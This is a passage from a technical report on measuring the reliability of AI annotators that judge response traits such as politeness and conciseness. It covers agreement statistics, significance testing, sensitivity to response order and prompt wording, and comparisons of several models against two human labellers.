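Several recent evaluations of AI annotators have adopted AC1 for this reason. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) replaced kappa with AC1 because one category was much more common in its data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out of its main results and reported AC1, raw agreement and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). For two labels, PABAK is 2 × p_o − 1, the same formula that Feedback Forensics uses. This formula sets chance agreement at 0.5, which random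 ordering justifies in Feedback Forensics but which is only a convention for a question such as whether a trait is relevant.

AC1 has an equally serious weakness. In the last row of the table, each annotator marks the trait as relevant in 5 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pair, and AC1 is still 0.89. For the two people judging politeness, AC1 is about 0.71, while kappa was 0.09. The annotator that always votes None would get an AC1 of about 0.84 against one of them.

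The better number depends on what the labels are for. If the aim is to learn whether two annotators see a difference in politeness in the same pairs, 0.09 is closer to the truth. AC1 is more useful if correctly finding no difference matters as much as correctly finding one, as it may when most pairs really are alike. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that AC1 and kappa values cannot be compared, so the terms commonly used to describe kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", don't apply to AC1.

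Krippendorff's alpha is another common alternative. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of legal document recommendation, gives its general form:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha allows any number of annotators, missing labels, and ordered scales on which a near miss counts for less than a large one. It doesn't solve the problem of a dominant label, because D_e shrinks along with the rarer label. With two annotators and two labels, alpha is usually almost the same as kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside both coefficients, so that a reader can tell inconsistent annotators from a lopsided set of labels. Adding the label frequencies would help further, since together with raw agreement they allow anyone to recalculate every coefficient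 in this section for two annotators and two labels.

### Hard pairs that drop out

Choice agreement has a different weakness. It covers only pairs where both annotators picked a response, so a None vote from either one excludes the pair. The pairs that remain are probably the easier ones.

Suppose a person has picked the more polite response in each of 100 pairs, of which 20 differ obviously in politeness and 80 are near-ties. One AI annotator also picks a response in every pair. It matches the person on all 20 obvious pairs and half of the near-ties, so its choice agreement is 60%. A second AI annotator is no better at judging politeness but votes None on the near-ties. Its choice agreement is 100%, because only the 20 obvious pairs are counted. Keeping only unanimous answers from several rounds of votes also leaves out doubtful pairs, which explains part of any resulting rise in choice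 agreement.

Strength is the same for both annotators. The first has 60 matches and 40 mismatches, which gives (60 − 40)/100 = 0.20. The second has 20 matches and no mismatches, which gives (20 − 0)/100 = 0.20. The two values are equal only because the first annotator's votes on near-ties were random and cancelled out.

The two people who labelled politeness had a choice agreement of 100%, based on about three pairs by the estimate above. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree on all three pairs one time in eight. Kappa is undefined for these choices because both people gave one and the same label to every pair.

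### Intervals and significance tests

A strength of 0.15 could partly reflect which conversations happened to be in the dataset. To show how much, Findeis and colleagues compute 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of votes from the original ones, with replacement, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. They then recalculate strength, and repeat the process 10,000 times. The spread of the results indicates how much strength would vary between samples of the same kind. For politeness, the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.17 on PRISM and from −0.01 to 0.02 on the Arena data.

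Comparisons of models use far fewer pairs. With about 500 prompts per model, the margin of error is roughly ±0.09 at most for a trait that applies to every pair, and about ±0.06 for one that applies to 40% of them. Small differences between two models' scores are therefore hard to interpret, even with a perfect annotator.

Findeis and colleagues also run a binomial test on each score. For a positive strength, the null hypothesis is that the two sets of labels agree with a probability of 0.5 or less. If k of n votes match, the p-value is the probability of at least k heads in n tosses of a fair coin:

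p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) / 2^n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i votes out of n. For a negative strength the test runs in the other direction. A result counts as significant if p is below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction, which divides that threshold by the number of tests. The table of four Claude models and 40 traits involves 160 tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/160, or about 0.0003.

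Without the Bonferroni correction, 160 tests at the 5% level would produce about 16 false alarms even if the models behaved identically. This is twice the 5% one would expect, because the sign of the score determines the direction of each test and chance can push a score either way. The correction reduces the chance of any false alarm in the whole table to at most about 10%, but it also makes small real differences more likely to go undetected.

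A result's statistical significance does not depend only on its strength. For offensiveness, a kappa of 0.74 corresponds to about 61 matches in 70 votes, which a fair coin would produce less than once in a billion attempts, although the strength is only 0.005. Politeness on the Arena data has a larger strength, 0.01, but its interval includes 0.

Neither the interval nor the test accounts for the annotator's errors. Each resample reuses the same votes, so an annotator that consistently mistakes length for politeness would produce a narrow interval around the wrong score. A larger dataset would make the interval even narrower.

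### Deciding whether an AI annotator can replace a person

None of these coefficients has a natural pass mark. A kappa of 0.4 between an AI annotator and a person might be poor for counting emojis but excellent for judging humour, where people may agree with one another no better than that. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore uses people's agreement with one another as the benchmark. Its test checks whether the AI annotator matches a group of people about as well as a member of that group does. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 labelled items.

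1. Leave out one person, j. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people whose label matches the AI annotator's, and the share whose label matches person j's.
2. Give the AI annotator a point if its share is at least as high as person j's, and give person j a point if the reverse holds. A tie gives both a point. Averaged over the items, the points give two advantage probabilities, ρ_AI and ρ_j.
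3. Test whether ρ_AI > ρ_j − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of AI annotation, and Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test is a paired t-test on the difference in points for each item.
4. Repeat this for every person. Then apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the wins to 5%.
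5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of people against whom the AI annotator passed. If it is at least 0.5, the AI annotator can replace a person.

Suppose two people vote that response A is more polite, a third votes None, and the AI annotator votes A. When the third person is left out, the remaining votes are both A. The AI annotator matches both and the third person matches neither, so only the AI annotator gets a point. When the first person is left out, the remaining votes are A and None. The AI annotator and the first person each match one of them, so both get a point.

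Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, on ten datasets. The dataset closest to the judgements in this report is MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations, each between a user and a different language model. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed the test on this dataset. GPT-4o's average advantage probability was 0.77, but this figure includes ties, which also count in the human annotators' favour. These models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current annotators. An annotator that fails the test also isn't necessarily worse than people, because with few items the t-test may miss a real advantage.

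The original test requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in large feedback datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one at random with the AI annotator's, then compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The annotator passes if disagreement (1 − α) grows by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. Across 18 language models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, annotators passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. On MultiPref, alpha was 0.28 among people, 0.33 with Gemini-3.1 Pro as the substitute and 0.12 with Llama-3.1-8B.

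The test permits a larger loss when humans disagree more, so it becomes too lenient when they hardly agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an annotator that answered at random began to pass once human agreement dropped below 0.1, and they recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. The two people who judged whether politeness applied had an agreement of 0.09. Neither version of the test can be run on their labels, because the original needs at least three people and the newer one needs at least three human labels for each item. Even adding a third person would probably not be enough without a clearer definition of when politeness applies.

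## Whether an annotator repeats its own answer

A second request is enough to test an annotator's reliability. Under the principle "is more polite", the annotator should choose the same response when the second request repeats the first, swaps the order of the two responses, rewords the principle, or covers politeness alone instead of in a list of traits. If the vote changes, something other than the politeness of the responses affected it.

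### Sending the same request again

Language models generate text partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, the servers that run them can return different answers to the same input.

Findeis and colleagues ran their standard annotator (Gemini-2.5-Flash with one vote per trait) three times, with different random seeds, on the 101 pairs that two people had labelled. They report how much its agreement with the people's combined labels varied between runs. The standard deviation of relevance agreement was 0.02 for conciseness, 0.01 for politeness and follow-up questions, and 0.00 for the other seven traits. With 101 pairs, a standard deviation that rounds to 0.00 means the number of matches differed by at most one between runs. The largest standard deviation of choice agreement was 0.04, for factual correctness.

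These numbers describe totals, which stay the same if a second run gains a match on one pair and loses one on another, even though two votes have changed. A small spread also shows only that the result is stable, not that it is accurate. When judging whether conciseness applied to a pair, the annotator matched the people only 59% of the time on average, and the low spread means that it did about equally badly in every run. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which has two small models score each response three times, reports how often the scores repeat exactly separately from how well they match human ratings.

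Studies of overall quality have compared repeated verdicts directly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures agreement between repeated runs with Krippendorff's alpha and counts how often a verdict changes when the responses swap places. It uses MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a harder set of response pairs.

| Annotator | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, MT-Bench | Alpha between runs, JudgeBench | Verdicts changed by a swap, JudgeBench |
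|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.935 | 12.3% | 0.906 | 16.4% |

*Rating Roulette* (2025) found much lower stability. On MT-Bench, its most reliable annotator, Qwen 3, had an alpha of 0.563 over three runs and gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases. The gap probably comes from differences in models, sampling settings and answer formats, so a stability figure from one study is a poor guide to how stable another annotator will be.

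*Rating Roulette* also found that stability depends on what the annotator is judging. When DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 rated news summaries, their repeated ratings agreed well on coherence and consistency but poorly on fluency. Stable votes on conciseness are therefore weak evidence that votes on politeness will be stable too.

Taking a majority vote over repeated trials reduces this noise, but slowly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which covers 29 tasks, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the verdict of 50 trials with 95% probability. Keeping only unanimous votes drops doubtful pairs instead of settling them, and with three votes, a pair that the annotator judges at random still has a one in four chance of being kept.

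### Swapping the order of the responses

On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B has both the highest alpha between runs in the table and the highest rate of verdicts changed by swapping the order of the responses. If an annotator always picks the second response in close cases, rerunning the same prompt can't reveal this bias. The two recent large models in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, changed at most 4% of their verdicts after a swap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a version of the model behind most Feedback Forensics results, changed 12% on one dataset and 22% on the other.

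Other recent tests found similar or higher rates of inconsistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of answers in 1,120 pairs and found that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases and Llama3-8B-Instruct in 76.2%.

*BayesJudge* (2026) found a preference for the second response on pairs of news summaries, whereas earlier research mostly described a preference for the first. Position affected 908 of Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdicts, 329 of GPT-4o-mini's and 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. In 794 of those 908 cases, Claude-Haiku-4.5 picked the second summary in both orders, and it picked the first in both orders only once. On MT-Bench, it was about as sensitive to order as GPT-4o-mini, so the size of this bias depends on the task as well as the annotator.

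The tests so far concern overall quality. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, comes closer to testing votes on single traits because its annotators compare two responses on six separate dimensions. The swap error, which is how often a verdict changed when the two responses switched places, averaged 31.4% across the six dimensions and eight annotators. The best annotator averaged 24.4%. These figures probably overstate the effect of position, because a change from a tie to a choice also counts as an error. Each order was also run only once, so the figures include changes that would have happened on a rerun in the same order. The averages don't show whether the error differs between dimensions.

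None of these experiments reports a swap rate for politeness, conciseness or enthusiasm. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) summarises earlier work reporting that position matters most when two responses are close in quality. If the same holds for traits, the order of the responses will decide many votes when two models are about equally polite.

### Discarding votes that change with the order

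Feedback Forensics shows each pair once in random order, while VibeCheck discards choices that depend on the order. An idealised example shows how each approach affects the scores.

Suppose one response in every pair really is more polite. An annotator judges the content in 80% of pairs, where it picks the right response 95% of the time and gives the same answer in both orders. In the other 20% it always picks the response in a particular position. With random order, it is right in half of those:

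agreement = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

κ = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

The annotator picks a response in every pair, so relevance is 1 and strength is also 0.72.

If the software keeps only votes that stay the same after a swap, it discards the other 20%. Agreement rises to 0.95 and kappa to 0.90, but relevance falls to 0.8, so strength is 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72, the same as before. The agreement score rises only because the hard pairs are left out, as happens when an annotator votes None on near-ties.

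This result does not depend on the numbers chosen. For any pair, let p₁ be the probability that the annotator picks the right response when it stands first, and p₂ the probability when it stands second. The pair's expected contribution to strength is the probability of a right vote minus the probability of a wrong one:

one random order: ½(2p₁ − 1) + ½(2p₂ − 1) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

both orders, keeping matching choices: p₁p₂ − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

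The two are equal if the annotator always picks a response and its two votes on a pair are independent. If the annotator can also declare a tie, the second method tends to give scores closer to zero, because a tie in either order removes the pair.

Swapping makes the estimate more precise but takes twice as many requests. In the example, the margin of error for strength over 500 pairs is about ±0.061 with one random order and ±0.047 with both orders. Using the same number of requests as swapping to judge 1,000 different pairs in random order would give about ±0.043, if enough prompts and responses are available. Random order is therefore a reasonable choice for an average over many prompts. Swapping is more useful when someone will read individual votes or wants to know how often position decided them. Neither method corrects the 5% of content judgements that are wrong in both orders.

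### Rewording the principle

To measure the effect of wording, a researcher has to separate it from rerun noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent each of 880 items to an annotator four times, twice with one instruction and twice with another that was meant to ask the same thing. One pair of instructions asked whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". Their measure is

ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep

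where JSS_para is the share of items with the same verdict under both wordings and JSS_rep is the share with the same verdict when the wording is repeated exactly. A negative value means that rewording changed more verdicts than rerunning did.

Averaged over the annotators stable enough to interpret, out of 25 tested, the results were:

| Task | ΔJSS |
|---|---|
| Rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
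| Judging whether a statement is factually correct | −0.057 |
| Picking the better of two responses | −0.045 |
| Picking the more relevant of two passages | −0.034 |

Only the first two of the four effects were clearly larger than the paper's threshold of 0.02 once the analysis allowed for similarities between models from the same vendor. One Gemini Flash model gave the same coherence rating 98.6% of the time when the instruction was repeated, but only 68.8% of the time when it was reworded.

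A small ΔJSS can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 5.4 percentage points on coherence, but it repeated its own rating just 67% of the time when the wording was identical, so it had less agreement to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results for annotators that repeat their own answers less than 90% of the time on a task.

Pairwise choices were more consistent than ratings, which is encouraging for trait votes. But coherence still showed the largest effect after its scale was reduced to two values, so the five-point scale does not fully explain the effect. Coherence is also a vague concept, and politeness may be similarly sensitive, though the experiment did not include politeness or any other style trait. It also had no independent check that the paired instructions had the same meaning, so part of the measured effect could be a reasonable response to a change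 in meaning.

Rewording has larger effects in some settings than in others. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Yagubyan in which switching between equivalent instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. That study used two annotators from one provider, with 50 repetitions per question. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) paraphrased scoring criteria for GPT-4o-mini and found larger shifts in methods that relied directly on the original text. The methods differed less when the criteria were short and clear; trait principles are short, but many are unclear.

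Feedback Forensics contains an unplanned test of wording in the near-opposites "is more verbose" and "is more concise". In Findeis and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o, all ten models have opposite signs on the two principles, as they should. The sizes differ, though:

| Model | Strength of "is more verbose" | Strength of "is more concise" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | 0.49 |
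| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.59 | −0.27 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0.09 | −0.07 |

GPT-5.3-Chat and Gemini-3.1-Pro are equally far from GPT-4o, in opposite directions, when the annotator judges which model "is more verbose". When it judges which "is more concise", GPT-5.3-Chat is nearly twice as far from GPT-4o as Gemini-3.1-Pro is. The choice of phrase therefore changes the relative sizes of the results but not their directions. Some of this difference may be legitimate, because the two phrases aren't exact opposites.

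### Asking about one trait or several

When one request lists several traits, earlier answers may influence later ones. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested this with pairwise comparisons, as in Feedback Forensics, although its tasks also involve images. GPT-4o judged response pairs either on one criterion per request or on all criteria at once. It did worse on every metric when it judged all criteria at once, even though the prompt told it to judge each one independently. The paper attributes this to a model being more likely to favour the same response throughout when it answers several questions together. This weakens the hypothesis in *Inverse Constitutional AI* that comparisons suffer little from such effects.

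For trait votes, that would mean that a response judged friendlier might also win on politeness and enthusiasm, whether or not it deserved to.

Two experiments with yes-or-no criteria suggest that the effect of combining criteria in one request depends on the annotator. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), combining them lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, became more likely to say that a criterion was met, by an amount that depended on the criterion's place in the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also reports lower reliability when one request contains several criteria.

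*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) identifies the order of the criteria as a separate source of bias. Shuffling the two responses does not remove it, since the criteria can stay in the same order. Findeis and colleagues report no comparison of single-trait and multi-trait requests, and none of the other experiments uses politeness, conciseness or enthusiasm. The size of the effect on these traits is therefore unknown, although it would be simple to test directly on a few hundred pairs.

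### Two tools with the same model

Findeis and colleagues' comparison of Feedback Forensics with VibeCheck, which used GPT-4o-mini in both tools, changes several parts of the procedure at once. These are the full scores for how strongly each of the ten traits was associated with experts' preferences:

| Trait | Feedback Forensics | VibeCheck |
|---|---|---|
| is more concise | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| is more verbose | 0.23 | −0.00 |
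| makes more confident statements | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| is more factually correct | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| provides more examples | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| uses more formal language | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| is more empathetic to the user | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| provides a numbered list format | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| is more polite | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The eight traits with matching signs include factual correctness, for which VibeCheck's score rounds to zero, so on three of the ten traits one tool found a clear association and the other found essentially none. The matching scores for politeness are reassuring, but they don't show that the tools chose the same responses, because different votes can add up to the same total.

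Chance is unlikely to explain the large gaps. The 95% interval for verbosity in Feedback Forensics runs from 0.16 to 0.30, and both tools used the same pairs. The selection of traits may explain a little of the difference. These ten had the strongest scores in Feedback Forensics, and the highest scores in any list tend to be slightly too high.

The different treatment of order can't explain much either. If both tools had received the same underlying choices, discarding the order-dependent ones would have changed the expected strength only through ties. To explain the difference, ties would have had to remove nearly all the useful votes on verbosity while leaving politeness at 0.12. It is more likely that GPT-4o-mini made different choices under the two prompts.

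VibeCheck's prompt differs in three ways that could have caused this. It describes both ends of a trait, includes the user's prompt, and asks about one trait per request. Dunlap and colleagues describe conciseness as a range from "verbose language and excessive details" to "minimal words to convey a point clearly". Findeis and colleagues wrote their own descriptions for the test, but similar wording would lead the annotator to judge wasted words rather than length. Experts may prefer longer responses but dislike padding, and these two preferences could cancel out in their votes. Seeing the user's prompt could also lead the annotator to judge padding rather than length, because it can then judge how much detail the question needed.

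Listing the traits together could have had the opposite effect in Feedback Forensics. When "is more verbose" and "is more concise" appear in the same request, a model may treat them as opposites and judge both by length. A general tendency to favour one response fits the results less well, because it should have raised the conciseness score along with the others, and that score was −0.25.

The Feedback Forensics result on verbosity is probably closer to the truth. Gemini-2.5-Flash's annotations also showed that experts favoured more verbose responses in the full MultiPref data, but they were made with the same prompt template and so could share any error it causes. A word count would be an independent check. To find the cause of the gap, a researcher would have to change one part of the procedure at a time, starting with the descriptions of the two ends.

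## Whether AI annotators agree with people

An AI annotator can give the same answer however the responses are ordered and the question is worded, and still misjudge which response is more polite. Findeis and colleagues therefore labelled a sample of response pairs by hand to validate their annotator. The earlier studies they cite compared people with AI annotators on overall preferences, not on single traits.

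### The human labels

Two people labelled the same 101 pairs from a random sample of the Chatbot Arena data, skipping other pairs because of their language or content. They judged the five traits that voters encouraged most and the five that voters encouraged least, according to an early version of the annotator that ran on GPT-4o-mini. These ten traits include conciseness and politeness but not enthusiasm. Each person made 1,010 judgements, first on relevance and then on choice, without seeing any AI votes.

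The project lacked the resources to recruit anyone else, so both human labellers are authors of the paper. They labelled blind and could not copy the AI annotator, but they knew what they meant by each principle. People who saw only the short phrases might agree less with each other and with the annotator.

The annotator's main scores compare it with a merged label, which follows these rules:

| One person | The other person | Merged label |
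|---|---|---|
| picks A | picks A | A |
| picks A | trait does not apply | A |
| trait does not apply | trait does not apply | does not apply |
| picks A | picks B | does not apply |

The second rule lets one person's opinion decide that a trait applies. Under the last rule, the AI annotator's choice agreement leaves out pairs on which the two people contradicted each other. This favors the annotator, because those pairs still count when the two people's choices are compared with each other.

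All the figures below come from the corrected revision of the study unless stated otherwise. The first version, which Findeis and colleagues posted in September 2025, had one labeller and 100 pairs, and Findeis's thesis reprints it. A later version added a second labeller, but its tables on human agreement wrongly included nine pairs that at least one labeller had skipped.

### How far the two people agree

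The last column of this table gives the number of pairs behind each score, estimated from agreement and kappa. Findeis and colleagues do not list these counts, though they mark scores that rest on three or fewer pairs.

| Trait | Relevance agreement | Kappa for relevance | Choice agreement | Pairs where both people picked a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.89 | about 57 |
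| is more concise | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.89 | about 57 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.92 | about 50 |
| is more factually correct | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 10 |
| has a more avoidant tone | 0.93 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 5 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 3 |
| refuses to answer the question | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 3 |
| is more polite | 0.78 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 2 or 3 |
| ends with a follow-up question | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2 |
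| more strictly follows the requested output format | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.88 | |

For factual correctness, the estimate starts from the relevance agreement of 0.90, which means 91 matches in 101 pairs, so only one person picked a response in the other 10. A kappa of 0.61 then implies chance agreement of about 0.75, which fits 10 pairs where both people picked a response and 81 where neither did. The choice agreement of 0.90 means they picked the same response in 9 of the 10 pairs where both picked one. For structured formatting, the figures would also allow 25 such pairs, but about 50 fits the annotators' scores better.

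Findeis and colleagues describe the mean choice agreement of 0.88 as high. It averages the values for ten traits, but five of those values come from three pairs or fewer, including the perfect score for politeness and the 0.50 for output format. Without those five traits the mean is 0.92, so the description is justified, at least for verbosity, conciseness and formatting, which have enough pairs.

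The two people agreed much less about when a trait applies. Their agreement was only slightly above chance for politeness and confidence, and only modestly above chance for verbosity and conciseness.

### Four annotators on the same pairs

Findeis and colleagues compared four AI annotators with the merged labels. Each annotator voted three times on every pair, and a choice counted only if all three votes agreed. Each cell gives relevance agreement, then choice agreement, both averaged over three runs.

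| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.52 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.72 / 0.97 |
| is more concise | 0.53 / 0.97 | 0.77 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.42 / 0.96 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.37 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.91 |
| is more factually correct | 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
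| has a more avoidant tone | 0.88 / – | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.85 | 0.51 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.87 |
| refuses to answer the question | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| is more polite | 0.72 / 0.87 | 0.74 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.87 | 0.79 / 1.00 |
| ends with a follow-up question | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
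| more strictly follows the requested output format | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.71 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.95 |

No annotator is best on everything. On conciseness, all four chose the same response as people at least 95% of the time, but GPT-5-mini agreed with people on relevance nearly twice as often as Gemini-2.5-Flash did. On politeness, Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed with people on relevance most often and GPT-5-mini least often. The annotators differed most in choice agreement on factual correctness, where GPT-5-mini reached 0.96 and GPT-4o-mini 0.63.

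Findeis and colleagues write that GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash show "far higher" choice agreement than GPT-4o-mini. That wording made more sense in the first version, where GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.68, including two scores of zero. With the second person's labels, the gap has shrunk to six or seven percentage points.

The researchers chose Gemini-2.5-Flash for most of their experiments, with one vote per pair because three would have tripled the cost. GPT-5-mini had a higher minimum score but cost notably more to run, mainly because it generates many reasoning tokens before it answers. If money is no concern, they recommend GPT-5-mini or a larger model with three votes.

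### The annotator behind the published results

The main results come from Gemini-2.5-Flash with one vote, so its scores in that setup matter most. The third column, also estimated from the human labels, shows the relevance agreement an annotator would get without reading the responses, by always answering "applies" or always answering "does not apply", whichever fits the trait better.

| Trait | Relevance agreement, one vote | Relevance agreement of a fixed answer | Choice agreement, one vote |
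|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| is more concise | 0.59 | about 0.82 | 0.95 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.81 | about 0.72 | 0.89 |
| is more factually correct | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| has a more avoidant tone | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| refuses to answer the question | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| is more polite | 0.74 | about 0.76 | 0.87 |
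| ends with a follow-up question | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| more strictly follows the requested output format | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

The fixed answers average at least 0.80, and so does Gemini-2.5-Flash. Findeis and colleagues give 0.5 as the agreement expected from random annotation, but that is the wrong comparison for traits that apply to nearly all pairs or to very few, and it makes 0.80 look like a larger improvement than it is. For example, GPT-4o-mini has a relevance agreement of 0.88 on avoidant tone, yet it has no choice agreement because it never picked a response in a pair where the merged label favors one.

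The relevance votes still have some value. The fixed answers were chosen with hindsight, and raw agreement does not show whether an annotator picks out the right pairs. On politeness, at least one person marked 24 or 25 pairs. The published scores are consistent with Gemini-2.5-Flash having picked a response either in about 31 pairs, including 15 of those, or in about 47 pairs, including 23 of them. Picking the same number of pairs at random would have found about 8 or 12 of them, respectively. Kappa with the merged label is roughly 0.4 in both cases. The annotator is therefore better than chance at identifying when politeness matters, but it reports a difference in politeness much more often than the people did.

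The instructions may explain part of that. The AI annotator's prompt requires a vote in doubtful cases, where a person could say that politeness did not apply. A study that gave people the same instructions could separate this effect from poor judgement.

#### Conciseness

When Gemini-2.5-Flash and the people both picked a response, they nearly always picked the same one, for a score of 0.95. This score probably represents about 42 matches in 44 pairs. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% interval from 0.85 to 0.99. This is good evidence that the annotator can identify the more concise response.

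Gemini-2.5-Flash is much worse at recognising when the question applies. On average, each person picked a response in about 73 of the 101 pairs under "is more verbose" and in nearly the same number under "is more concise". Since people treated the two phrases as about equally applicable, the gap in the larger Arena sample, 96% against 47%, comes from Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-5-mini shows no sign of this problem, with relevance agreement of 0.81 and 0.80 on the two traits.

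#### Politeness

The choice agreement of 0.87 corresponds to about 13 matches in 15 pairs or 20 in 23. The interval runs from 0.62 to 0.96 for 15 pairs and from 0.68 to 0.95 for 23. The annotator is clearly better than chance, but it could be picking the wrong response in anywhere from about one pair in twenty to one in three.

Most of these matches are also with only one person's choice. Of the 24 or 25 merged politeness labels, 22 come from pairs where one person picked a response and the other thought politeness did not apply. So the 0.87 mainly shows that when one person and Gemini-2.5-Flash both noticed a difference in politeness, they usually agreed on which response was more polite. It does not show that most people would have noticed the difference.

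#### Factual correctness

This choice agreement, 0.64, is the lowest of the ten. It is based on at most 19 pairs, and even with all 19 the interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.81, which includes 0.5, or chance. The two people agreed on 9 of the 10 pairs where both picked a response, so the labels do not look especially noisy. GPT-5-mini reached 0.96 when three matching votes were required, which suggests a stronger annotator can do better here, although that figure is also based on at most 19 pairs.

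Checking facts also differs from judging style, because the annotator may not know the answer. This result is therefore weak evidence about how well the annotator judges tone.

#### The claim of strong agreement

Findeis and colleagues say the study confirms "strong agreement with human judgements". The claim is well supported for choices on verbosity, conciseness and structured formatting, the three traits with dozens of pairs. For politeness it is plausible but unproven. The perfect scores on refusals and follow-up questions are encouraging, but at most 5 pairs had a merged label for refusals and at most 12 for follow-up questions. For choices on factual correctness and for relevance on conciseness, the study is evidence against the claim.

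### One vote or three

Asking Gemini-2.5-Flash three times and keeping only unanimous choices raised mean choice agreement from 0.88 to 0.95. About half of the increase comes from one trait, "more strictly follows the requested output format", where agreement rose from 0.67 to 1.00, probably on six pairs at most. Politeness also rose to 1.00, but on only about ten pairs, and the confidence interval for ten matches out of ten extends down to 0.72. On verbosity, conciseness and formatting, which have the most data, agreement rose by only one or two percentage points, and this gain may come from dropping hard pairs rather than from better judgement.

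The effect on relevance agreement varied by trait:

| Trait | One vote | Three matching votes |
|---|---|---|
| is more concise | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| is more verbose | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| is more polite | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| more strictly follows the requested output format | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.67 | 0.82 |

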